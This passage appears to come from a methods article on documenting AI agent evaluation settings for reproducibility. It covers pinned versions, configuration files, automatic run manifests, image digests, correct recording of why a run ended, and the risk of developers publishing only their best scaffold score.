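Evaluators can report most of the settings in the table above by publishing the exact package versions and the configuration file. The installed code contains any values the configuration file leaves out, and later releases don't change what the old version did. Evaluators therefore don't need to write out every default, even if a framework has dozens of settings that change every few weeks. A written list can also be short enough to read. Zhang and colleagues' full specification of three scaffolds has 25 rows, and their short card for one of them has seven.

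Reporting can also be automatic. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agents so that they save a manifest at the end of every run. They describe the code as a demonstration rather than a finished product. Their validator detects missing fields and wrong data types but not implausible values, so it accepts a manifest with a temperature of 999.

A pinned version and a configuration file do not record a limit that a hosting service overrode, so the software should also print the settings in force. If the evaluator identifies the rest of the software environment by a tag, that environment is not fixed either, because someone can later attach the tag to a different image. A digest always refers to the same image, but it helps only if the evaluator keeps that image. Hosted models and commercial scaffolds may disappear, and then the log is the best substitute.

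A configuration file can't contain the reason a run ended, because that is an outcome of the run, so the software has to record it correctly. Joshi recommends recording exactly one reason for the end of every turn, but Joshi's own scaffold stored a model's reply as complete when the connection had closed without giving a reason. An evaluator can test for this error by interrupting a few runs and checking what the software records.

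Some researchers would avoid the reporting problem by running every model in one standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a fair way to compare models, but the ranking applies only to that scaffold, and its settings still need to be public. They also acknowledge that disclosure does not stop a developer from trying several scaffolds and publishing only the best score. If the developer also reported how many scaffolds it tried, readers could better judge that risk.
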